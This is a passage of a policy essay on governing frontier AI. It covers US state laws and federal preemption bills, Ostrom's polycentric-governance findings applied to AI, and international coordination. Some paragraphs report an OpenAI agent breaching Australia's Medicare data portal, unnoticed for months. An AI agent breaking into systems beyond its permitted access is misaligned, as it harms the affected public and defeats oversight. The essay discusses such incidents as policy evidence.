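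The political scientist Jenna Bednar argues in *The Robust Federation* (2009) that a federation needs several imperfect safeguards. The national government may encroach on the states, and states may neglect their duties or push burdens onto each other. Courts, voters, political parties, the division of the national government into branches, and retaliation by other governments each deter some of these abuses. A court can rule on a minor violation but depends on others to enforce its judgment. Mass resistance is a much stronger threat, but it isn't a credible response to a minor violation. Four independent safeguards that each stopped 40% of violations would together stop 87%. The figure would be lower if one party controlled several of them.

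### Which government should do what

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates argued that local governments should handle a task when people in different places want different things, and that a central government should handle it when the effects spill across borders. Suppose two states would ideally set the strictness of a rule at 2 and 6, and each state's loss is the square of the gap between its ideal and the actual rule. A national rule of 4 gives each state a loss of 4, for a total of 8. If each state sets its own rule and neither rule affects the other state, the total loss is zero.

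Catastrophic risk does not meet that condition. A safety rule might cost the state adopting it $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the country's population. California has roughly 11.5% of the population, so it would receive about $1.15 billion of the benefit and have a slight reason to adopt the rule. Massachusetts has about 2%, so it would receive $0.2 billion and decline, although the country would gain $9 billion overall.

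Harm from an AI model can cross state borders, which is a good argument for a national minimum, or floor. But a state's rule can also burden people outside the state. If California delays a model, people in Texas may have to wait for it, and they have no vote in California. That is an argument for a national maximum, or ceiling. Much of the American dispute is about whether Congress should set a floor or a ceiling, though people often describe it as a choice between a national rule and none.

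State control is better suited to consumer harm. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a child or a hiring system discriminates, the victim usually lives where the company sold the product, and states differ over how much protection to provide. But a state may need to regulate how a company builds its model in order to regulate what it sells. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that rules on offering a chatbot to the public are easy to classify as regulating use, while rules that require changes to its training are harder to classify that way.

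Data-center siting is even more local, because neighbors bear the noise and compete for land and water. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, counts more than 40 local measures on data centers in ten states this November, and voters chose limits in all but one. According to Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the country's planned capacity expansion. Local governments therefore have some power over computing. A county can keep out a data center, but it has no say over which models would be trained there, and the developer can build elsewhere.

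Some effects of data centers cross state borders because the centers draw on regional power grids. In September, the House passed a bill that would direct state utility regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need. Many tasks have both local and national parts, which is one reason Elinor Ostrom favored nested levels of government.

### What the state laws require

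California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to disclose their practices, and neither requires them to get the state's permission before releasing a model. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and place the heaviest duties on large developers. A large developer must publish a plan that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to use or release a model. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments.

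New York's law gives developers less time to report a serious incident than California's SB 53 does, and it requires large developers to file ownership information. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires an internal channel for anonymous reports. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which Trahan describes as the first law in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers.

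| Law or bill | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audits | Maximum ordinary civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Annual | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Great American AI Act draft | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

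These laws are already a small experiment. If developers can meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, it will be hard to argue that a national law must give them 15 days. Audits in Illinois could show what independent reviewers find when a developer has to give them access.

### The fight over preemption

In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In November, Republicans were circulating a new version, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trahan recounts that the White House tried and failed to add such a ban to a defense bill.

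Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right that an order to federal officials cannot repeal a state's statute. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It can't win just by showing that California's rules affect companies elsewhere. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork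 from tightly confined pigs, although most of the pork came from other states.

The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws. In March, it asked Congress to override those that impose "undue burdens" but to preserve some state authority, Biometric Update reported. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal regulation could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act.

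Weingast's game helps explain why states did better in 2025 than Colorado did in 2026. A ten-year ban threatened every state at once, and senators of both parties rejected it. Colorado faced lawsuits over its own law from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law with a weaker one, which the governor signed on May 14, according to Broadband Breakfast. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had already delayed its law in 2025. Still, the withdrawal of broadband money and the threat of a lawsuit both make a state worse off if it holds out, as in the version of the game where a challenge reduces a player's payoff by 3.

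Congress returned to the question in June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. State laws on the use of AI would have remained in force, as would general laws such as those on civil rights and product liability.

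The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws by imposing similar duties nationwide. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn a minimum standard into "a federal ceiling".

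After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, the consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, to the bill's preemption and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

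The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report when releasing one. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also need a published safety plan and an annual audit. Companies with $10 billion in such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organization. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

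The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Developers could demand a hearing and go to court. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a model on these grounds, which might limit the informal licensing that developers faced this summer. But an administration could still try to cite another reason, such as export control.

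In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the restriction appears to cover laws already in force despite the word "new". The summary gives no expiry date for the restriction, whereas the one in the June draft would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it.

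The Senate's draft would go further in some ways. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, says it would require the most advanced developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The law would also override state AI laws. In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks and had not published any text.

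Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would need no license. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

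### After the midterm elections

The Democrats' victory on November 3 moved the House proposals toward a federal floor. On November 19, Trahan published a plan to rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. The same day, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican helping to write the act, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

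| Proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 executive order | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | In force, with no court ruling yet on the state laws |
| Great American AI Act draft | Overrides them for three years | Reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Overrides them on transparency, audits and incident reports | Never enacted; Trahan is rewriting it |
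| Senate draft | Overrides them | Its Republican negotiators lose their majority in January |
| Anthropic's bill | Overrides some | Anthropic has promised to revise it |
| FRONTIER Act, November plan | Keeps stronger ones | Planned for the new Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Keeps stronger ones | Outline published, bill text still to come |

None of these bills is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will have to start again. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The new majorities improve the odds, but Democrats would still need Republican support. Based on the early results Hashim gives, they could hold 56 Senate seats and up to 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four more senators to end debate on a bill, and 11 Republican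 senators and 29 Republican representatives to reach the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first few months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity for lighter rules. Both views are guesses, because Trump has changed course on AI several times this year. But deadlock leaves the state laws in force, which gives the companies and officials who want preemption a reason to accept stronger safety duties in exchange. They would have less reason to do so if the Justice Department won in court.

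### What a state can check

A state can bind developers that want to do business there. Because a developer trains one model for the whole country, a large state's rules can also affect what developers do elsewhere. Once a company has published a safety plan for California, anyone can read it. An incident reported to New York within 72 hours is also harder to hide from Congress.

State officials also have the independence that federal testers lack, but their motives are more mixed, since California earns tax revenue from AI companies and other states would like to attract them. Their enforcement powers are also weak. A $1 million fine is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, so the embarrassment of a violation may matter more to the company than the fine. A state that can only demand a report has no good way to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

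States have much less power over the federal government's own use of AI. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has barred states from controlling federal operations without Congress's consent. California could not have forbidden the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance, even if its voters clearly objected. A state might not even know about such use. The FRONTIER Act would do little to help, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

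States can still withhold their help. Under *Printz*, the federal government can't order state police to act on the recommendations of a federal AI system, though it can attach conditions to funding. States could also refuse to hand over some of the records such a system would need. Prosecution under state law is another possible restraint, because a president can pardon only federal crimes. But federal officers usually have immunity when they act within their lawful authority, so such prosecutions would matter mainly when an official had clearly exceeded it.

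A central project would put even more AI development outside the states' authority. California can regulate a private company's training run, but it would need permission from Congress to regulate one that the federal government conducted. People who propose such a project should therefore count the loss of state oversight among its disadvantages, alongside the loss of competing developers.

### The case for one national rule

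The best argument for a single rule is that states are poorly equipped to judge the most dangerous models. Some tests involve classified information about weapons, and few states could afford a large staff of specialists. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal testing center, up from $15 million. A federal order could also stop a model everywhere, while a state could at most keep the model out of its own market.

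The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte also argues for a uniform standard instead of a "patchwork of state regulations". Fifty different audits of the same model would waste time that developers could spend on safety. One state might even require a company to publish a security flaw that another state requires it to keep secret. So far, though, the burden looks modest, because the three state laws are similar and their main duties apply to large companies. Where only the deadlines differ, a company can comply with every law by meeting the shortest one.

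The case against overriding state AI laws starts with the president's control over federal regulators. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss anyone who ran a federal AI regulator. If Congress overrode state laws and a president then told the regulator to ignore a favored developer, nobody else could impose the duties the regulator failed to enforce. The June draft addressed part of this problem by letting state attorneys general receive developers' confidential reports and enforce the federal rules, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act keeps a similar arrangement. This would protect against lax enforcement but not against weak or outdated rules, because state officials could enforce only what Congress had written.

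A federal ceiling on state regulation would be particularly risky for a technology that changes faster than Congress legislates. States could respond to a new danger within months, while a federal correction might need 60 senators and the president's signature. An expiry date helps because the states would recover their powers if Congress did nothing, but even three years is a long time to wait in frontier AI.

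Opponents of state laws also argue that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trahan answers that SB 53 has been in force since January and many of the world's leading AI companies are still in California. So a disclosure law hasn't driven them out in its first year, but that is weak evidence of what stricter state rules would do.

On balance, a federal floor is the better choice for catastrophic risk. It would solve the Massachusetts problem, in which a state has too little reason to protect people outside its borders, without making the federal government the only source of protection. The power to stop a model in an emergency should be national because the harm would be national. Congress could reduce duplication by requiring states to accept a single audit or incident report if it meets the strictest applicable standard.

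A federal floor needs a fair way to decide which state laws are "more protective", an issue Broadband Breakfast raises about Trahan's plan. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. A duty to publish more test results is harder to classify, because it could help outsiders find a danger or help criminals exploit it. If the secretary of commerce made that decision, the president could remove state laws through a subordinate. Federal judges should decide instead, and the state law should stay in force until they rule, unless a developer cannot comply with both state and federal law.

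## Polycentric governance: Ostrom's findings and whether frontier AI fits them

Federalism places each town inside one state and each state inside one nation, but many problems cross those borders. A river basin, for example, may cover parts of several states, so governments sometimes create an agency just for the basin. Polycentric governance allows such overlapping bodies.

Vincent and Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying when polycentric governance works. Their evidence comes mostly from police departments, water supplies, fisheries and forests. Much of it applies well to using AI, but less applies to developing the most dangerous models.

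### Police departments, large and small

In the 1950s and 1960s, many American reformers wanted to merge the cities, counties and special districts of each metropolitan area into one government, because they saw the overlap as wasteful. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren disagreed in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They argued that separate governments could work as a coherent system if they competed, made contracts with each other and had somewhere to take their disputes. They left it to researchers to find out where this happened.

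The paper separates providing a service from producing it. A small city can decide how much policing its residents want and then pay the county to supply it, so it controls the service without running a police academy. The right size for a government also depends on the problem. Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, repeats the paper's example of Pasadena, a California city that suffered from smog but was too small to control the causes.

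Elinor Ostrom tested reformers' belief that bigger police departments give better service. *Riding in Cars with Boys*, a study of her methods, describes how she measured police work through fieldwork and surveys of the people it served. In Indianapolis, her team compared three small suburbs that had their own police with three neighborhoods served by the big city department. They chose similar neighborhoods so that differences in wealth or housing would not distort the results. Suburban residents generally reported better service. Near Chicago, the team studied two poor, mostly Black suburbs with tiny police budgets. Chicago spent about 14 times as much on policing similar neighborhoods, but people there received about the same level of service.

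A later study covered 80 metropolitan areas. In her Nobel lecture, published in 2010, Ostrom said the research had found no case in which a large, centralized police department outperformed smaller ones across several measures in similar neighborhoods. Small and medium-sized departments did better at direct services such as patrolling and answering calls, while crime laboratories and radio communications benefited from scale. The most efficient metropolitan areas therefore had many departments on patrol and only a few organizations running the laboratories.

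The findings also supported community policing, in which officers work closely with a neighborhood's residents. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that this approach was generally ineffective once departments across the country adopted it, and attributes this to how federal, state and local agencies influenced one another. Results from a few independent suburbs may not hold once higher levels of government become involved.

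Testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon is like running a crime laboratory. Both take expensive equipment and rare expertise, so a few well-funded testers should outperform fifty small ones. Deciding whether a chatbot belongs in a school is closer to police patrolling, because people at the school know things that a distant agency doesn't.

### The eight design principles

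Fisheries and irrigation systems are common-pool resources, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who shared a pasture would ruin it, because each would keep all of the profit from adding an animal while the damage to the grass would fall on everyone. Many scholars concluded that only private ownership or government control could save such resources.

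Elinor Ostrom found communities that had managed shared resources for generations, sometimes centuries, without relying on government control or private ownership. Unlike the herders in Hardin's pasture, who had no rules, these communities made rules and enforced them. *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight design principles shared by the lasting systems. The eighth is nested levels, in which small groups manage local matters inside larger bodies that handle wider ones. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin 2023) points out that Ostrom made the connection to polycentric governance explicit in the subtitle of her Nobel lecture.

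Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked Ostrom's design principles against 91 later studies. They scored each study from one (highly unsupportive) to five (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Nine theoretical works averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism was abstract rather than based on field evidence.

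The review also coded 77 cases. The table shows how often communities succeeded when they met a principle and when they didn't. The totals vary because many case reports left out some of the principles or had no clear outcome.

| Principle | Successes among cases that met it | Successes among cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
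| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties that rise with the offense | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
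| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Governments respect users' right to organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested levels | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Accountable monitors had the strongest association with success and nested levels had the weakest, which narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that small groups can govern themselves is therefore better than the evidence that adding layers helps them.

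These are associations, and the causation may be reversed in some of them. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India in which guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards after the damage had begun. The caution in the title of the same team's 2009 working paper, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, still applies.

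Two forests in Nepal suggest why accountability matters. In one, households hired two guards, paid them and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards and residents had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much timber from the second forest.

Ostrom's laboratory experiments suggest why rules work better when people choose them. Participants who drew money from a shared fund but couldn't talk to each other took far too much. Those who could talk and chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the highest possible joint return. People often restrain themselves if they believe others are doing the same, and monitoring gives them grounds for that belief.

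### Coordination and unequal power

Many centers of authority can exist side by side without coordinating. *Polycentric Systems of Governance* (Carlisle and Gruby, 2019) sets out a model of the conditions under which they do coordinate. The model defines a polycentric system by its centers' independence and mutual adjustment, and lists seven further conditions that make good results more likely. The centers try different rules, work at several levels, and together have authority over the whole problem. General rules limit what any center can do. The centers also have ways to learn from each other, hold decision-makers accountable and settle disputes.

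Carlisle warns that even a system with all of these features may perform badly. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, several bodies had the same duties in controlling infectious disease, so each could leave the work to the others, and citizens didn't know whom to blame. In Palau, Carlisle studied a fishery that local communities had once managed by themselves. National agencies and outside organizations later joined in, reducing local authority, but the system didn't work better with more decision-making centers.

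American oversight of AI could easily develop the Eastern Cape's problem. If a dangerous model caused a disaster, its developer, the Commerce Department, the NSA and CAISI could each claim that one of the others should have stopped it.

Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that research on polycentric systems has neglected unequal power. They distinguish three kinds of power: formal authority to make rules, discretion over how to apply them, and the ability of actors such as lobbyists and the media to influence what people regard as the problem. Two systems may divide formal authority to the same degree even though a few actors make most of the decisions in one of them.

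Under the European Union's water law, local officials who sided with farmers weakened the standards for their river basins. In a United Nations program to protect forests, governments, local elites and foreign carbon traders got around the safeguards for Indigenous communities. Such behavior can go unnoticed when there are many participants, because outsiders struggle to follow them all. Morrison and colleagues think power can also help, since a strong actor can push a divided system toward its goal.

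The criticism applies strongly to AI, where the number of oversight bodies is a poor measure of how divided power is. The government's informal power to delay releases would not appear on a chart of formal authorities. Developers also have far more money and technical staff than most of the bodies that oversee them. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, reports that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels grew by more than half in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million.

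### Whether frontier AI is a commons

Model weights are not a common-pool resource in Ostrom's sense, because a developer can keep them private and running one copy doesn't use up another. Computing power does get used up, but its owners can easily exclude other people. Developers do share exposure to accidents and misuse with everyone else. They have the same incentive to cut corners on safety that Hardin's herders had to overgraze, since a developer that does so keeps the extra profit while much of the risk falls on outsiders.

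The comparison has limits because fish stocks usually decline over years, whereas an AI model may gain a dangerous ability within one training run. Fishers can also see their catches shrinking, but nobody can measure how much safety remains.

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) takes a broader view of what counts as a commons. Copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, but somebody has to store, correct and document it. On this view, communities can govern data, models, computing power, evaluations and energy together. The paper's examples include data cooperatives, which let members control how others use their information, and BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on publicly funded supercomputers.

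Such projects could give universities and small organizations alternatives to the leading companies, and give outside researchers models to study, but they do not give the public control over those companies' models. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that computing power is a bottleneck, since only a few firms and states have enough to train frontier models. Free-riding is another problem, because people can use what a commons produces without contributing to it.

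*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles inside companies, as rules for groups of employees and AI agents. That could help a developer manage its agents, but the harder problem here is how outsiders can restrain the developer.

### Boundaries, local rules and participation

The first principle, clear rules on who the users are, seems easy to satisfy for developers, because only a few organizations can afford to train a frontier model and a regulator could list them by name. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, the users are no longer a group that could agree on rules. In the review, only 2 of the 24 communities without clear rules on users succeeded, so unclear membership is a serious weakness.

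Critics say this principle is too rigid, since herders in the Sahel, a dry region south of the Sahara, share overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as they go. People who download a model anonymously cannot negotiate this way because they cannot find or talk to each other.

Local rules are a better fit for the use of AI. In *When Decentralization Fails*, a Cosmos Institute essay, Chalmers argues that oncologists should govern AI in cancer medicine because they learn how it performs by using it. A licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on tools its members consider unsafe, and insurers could charge doctors more if they ignored professional standards. One commenter objected that professions also protect their own jobs. Taxi drivers, for example, might declare a competing technology unsafe whether or not it was. Publishing the evidence behind such judgments would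 make self-interest harder to hide.

Training rules can't vary by place in the same way, because developers usually train one model for users everywhere. The benefits are also out of proportion to the burdens, since investors and customers gain the most from a powerful model while people who never use it share the risk.

The people whom frontier AI could harm have little say in its rules. Only Californians can elect the legislators who could change their state's AI law, even though a model trained there could also harm Australians. In Ostrom's villages, the people who made the rules had to live with the results, whereas the people who make decisions about frontier AI bear only a small part of the possible harm.

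### Monitoring and the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government didn't learn about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Until then, the government responsible for the portal couldn't investigate the breach or warn anyone. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

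In a Peruvian irrigation system that Cox and colleagues describe, farmers water one section of land before moving on to the next, so neighbors can see when someone takes too much. Monitoring takes almost no extra effort because it is part of their normal work. AI developers work in private. Rivals can't watch each other's training runs, and the people with the most at stake may not know there is anything to look for.

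Ostrom found that monitors did best when they were users of the resource or answered to its users. In frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is a tester who answers to the people who could be harmed. Taken literally, the finding would also support letting developers monitor themselves. But self-monitoring can work in a village because the farmers who waste water also suffer when it runs out, whereas an AI developer can profit from a risk whose victims live in another country.

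A reporting deadline would solve part of the problem. Under New York's 72-hour rule, developers report only to New York. A similar duty to warn the affected government would have helped Australia only if OpenAI had quickly noticed what its agent had done. Auditors should therefore check how well a developer can detect its agents' misconduct, as well as how fast it reports it.

### Penalties, disputes and the right to organize

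In a lasting commons, a first offense usually brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated offenses bring larger ones. A mild first penalty keeps people in the group after an honest mistake. American penalties for AI developers don't escalate this way. They are either state fines that the largest companies would barely notice or measures as severe as those used against Anthropic this year. A graduated system might start with a public warning for a late report, then move to fines that rise with revenue, closer outside supervision, and finally a halt to new training runs.

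Disputes over AI are also slow and expensive. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a water court in Valencia, Spain, that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between irrigation communities. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, has gone through two courts and still isn't over. A company worth billions can afford such litigation, but a small hospital or a local school board would struggle to.

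The seventh principle protects people's right to make their own institutions. American developers have some freedom to adopt safety rules together, but antitrust law makes competitors wary of agreeing to limit output, and a joint pause might count as such an agreement. The government can also punish a company for keeping its own limits, as the Pentagon did with its designation of Anthropic.

Still, AI developers should have less freedom to organize than fishers. Villagers who agree to catch fewer fish bear most of the loss themselves, but companies that agree to slow down could use the agreement to raise prices or keep out new rivals. Congress could address this by permitting joint safety measures only if the companies publish them and a court can strike them down.

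### When one failure harms everyone

Ostrom expected many rules to fail. Communities tried a rule, saw what happened and adjusted it, and neighboring communities could copy whatever worked. Carlisle quotes her example of a coast with several fisheries, where one policy change in ten fails. If a single agency governs the coast, a change has a 10% chance of failing everywhere. If three independent authorities each govern one fishery, the chance that all three changes fail is 0.1³, or one in 1,000.

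The example assumes that each failure stays local. If a failure in any one fishery would ruin the whole coast, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the chance of disaster is 27.1% with three authorities, compared with 10% with a single agency.

| Independent authorities | Chance that all fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 10 | One in 10 billion | 65.1% |

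Both kinds of failure occur with AI. If one state adopts a bad rule on chatbots in schools, the others can learn from it. Published weights that help people build biological weapons would endanger everyone, including people in countries that had banned publishing them.

Some of Ostrom's principles lose most of their value when harm is irreversible. Graduated penalties work only if there will be a chance to punish a later offense more severely. A group can fit rules to its conditions by trial and error only if it can survive its errors. Settling a dispute after a catastrophe can at best compensate the survivors. Variety among the centers, one of Carlisle and Gruby's conditions, becomes a weakness if the most permissive center can expose everyone to the harm.

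Boundaries and monitoring become more important, but they have to work before the harm occurs. That means controlling who can copy the weights and testing a model before its developer releases it or gives it access to outside systems. People who would bear the risk also need a say beforehand in how much risk a developer may take.

Some learning is possible even then, because serious accidents often follow smaller ones. The Medicare breach did little direct damage, but it showed that an agent could get into a government system and that a warning could take months. Developers can also skip tests or report late more than once, so graduated penalties could discourage both. But this approach relies on warnings, and nobody knows how many will come before a disaster or whether people will take them seriously.

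### A higher level that can step in

Chalmers would divide the work in a similar way. Professional bodies, universities and open-source communities would set norms for using AI in their own fields. Governments would have to coordinate at a higher level on the security of frontier weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In Valencia, the higher level sets basic rules and leaves farmers' associations to allocate the water in each canal.

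The essay is skeptical of activists who would replace corporate AI with small models owned by communities. Somebody would still have to pay for the computing power, set technical standards and settle disagreements between communities. A small, organized group could also dominate community meetings. These objections are persuasive against a plan to replace the leading developers, but weaker against community projects that operate alongside those developers.

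Besides basic rules, a polycentric system needs a body that can act when a lower level fails. In Maine, local groups of lobster fishers called "harbor gangs" control who may fish and make many of the daily rules, while the state protects the breeding stock. According to Carlisle, state regulators have also intervened when local failures threatened the fishery. With AI, a national authority could let hospitals and schools make their own decisions but stop a model that crossed a defined threshold of danger.

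The power to step in is also dangerous. Vincent Ostrom and his coauthors warned in 1961 that asking higher levels of government to settle conflicts tends to centralize control. In the United States, the executive branch would probably be the one to step in, so a president could call a disfavored company's model dangerous and a favored company's model safe.

Chalmers hopes that a dense network of professional bodies, insurers and buyers will force developers to satisfy many different demands. That would give outsiders some influence, but Chalmers accepts that the network cannot change who controls the most powerful models. A hospital that refuses to buy a model can't stop the developer from using it internally, or the military from using it in secret.

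The higher level therefore needs real power, but it should be able to use it only when a published trigger is met, and only briefly unless a judge approves more time.

### One international institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of international institutions to ask whether AI needed one of its own. A single organization would be more efficient and could carry more political weight. It might also stop countries from taking each issue to whichever forum suited them best. But it could be slow to adapt and would have trouble attracting many members while imposing strict rules.

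The paper concluded that the design of a central institution mattered a great deal, because locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. It predicted that fragmentation would probably continue for some time and recommended watching whether the separate institutions began to coordinate by themselves or proved inadequate.

Six years later, the evidence points more toward inadequacy. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and reports that companies are unsure which rules and standards to follow. It recommends making national rules and standards more consistent, which would not require a world regulator. A 2026 Chatham House analysis concludes that no international body has made substantial progress on governing AI.

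According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry by treaty, because it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Countries without frontier developers often care more about access to the technology than about regulating it. The United Nations usually works by consensus, so the least willing members can weaken an agreement.

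Chatham House's description of Washington as preferring to shield the industry from any regulation is already dated, because the administration has since blocked models and delayed a release. Those actions increased the government's control over American developers but didn't commit it to any rules it would share with China, so they did little to end the deadlock.

Late in her career, Elinor Ostrom argued that cities, regions and countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions without waiting for a global treaty, trying different methods and learning from each other. The argument works well for climate change because every ton of carbon that one city avoids helps, even if another city does nothing. Restraint in AI doesn't always add up this way, because if one country withholds a dangerous model and another publishes an equivalent, the first country's caution achieves little.

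Chatham House thinks a lasting international system may emerge only in response to a crisis. That has happened in other fields, but waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for a technology whose first major one might be irreversible. Smaller agreements could come sooner. Governments could promise to warn each other within days when an AI agent from one country breaks into systems in another. This would need no new institution and would avoid China's objection, because nobody would have to reveal a model's weights. Under such a promise, Australia could have known about the Medicare breach in June if OpenAI had detected it promptly and told Washington.

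## Evidence from divided armies and nuclear weapons

Armies are a harder test of whether dividing authority restrains a faction than police departments or fisheries, because an army can overthrow a government. Many rulers have split their armed forces to protect themselves, and after the Second World War the United States tried to divide control of its nuclear weapons.

### Rival armed forces

Some rulers keep presidential guards, militarized police or militias outside the army's chain of command, so that no one commander controls all the country's troops. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It is meant to prevent coups, in which soldiers or other insiders illegally try to remove the head of government. Nearly half of coup attempts succeed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

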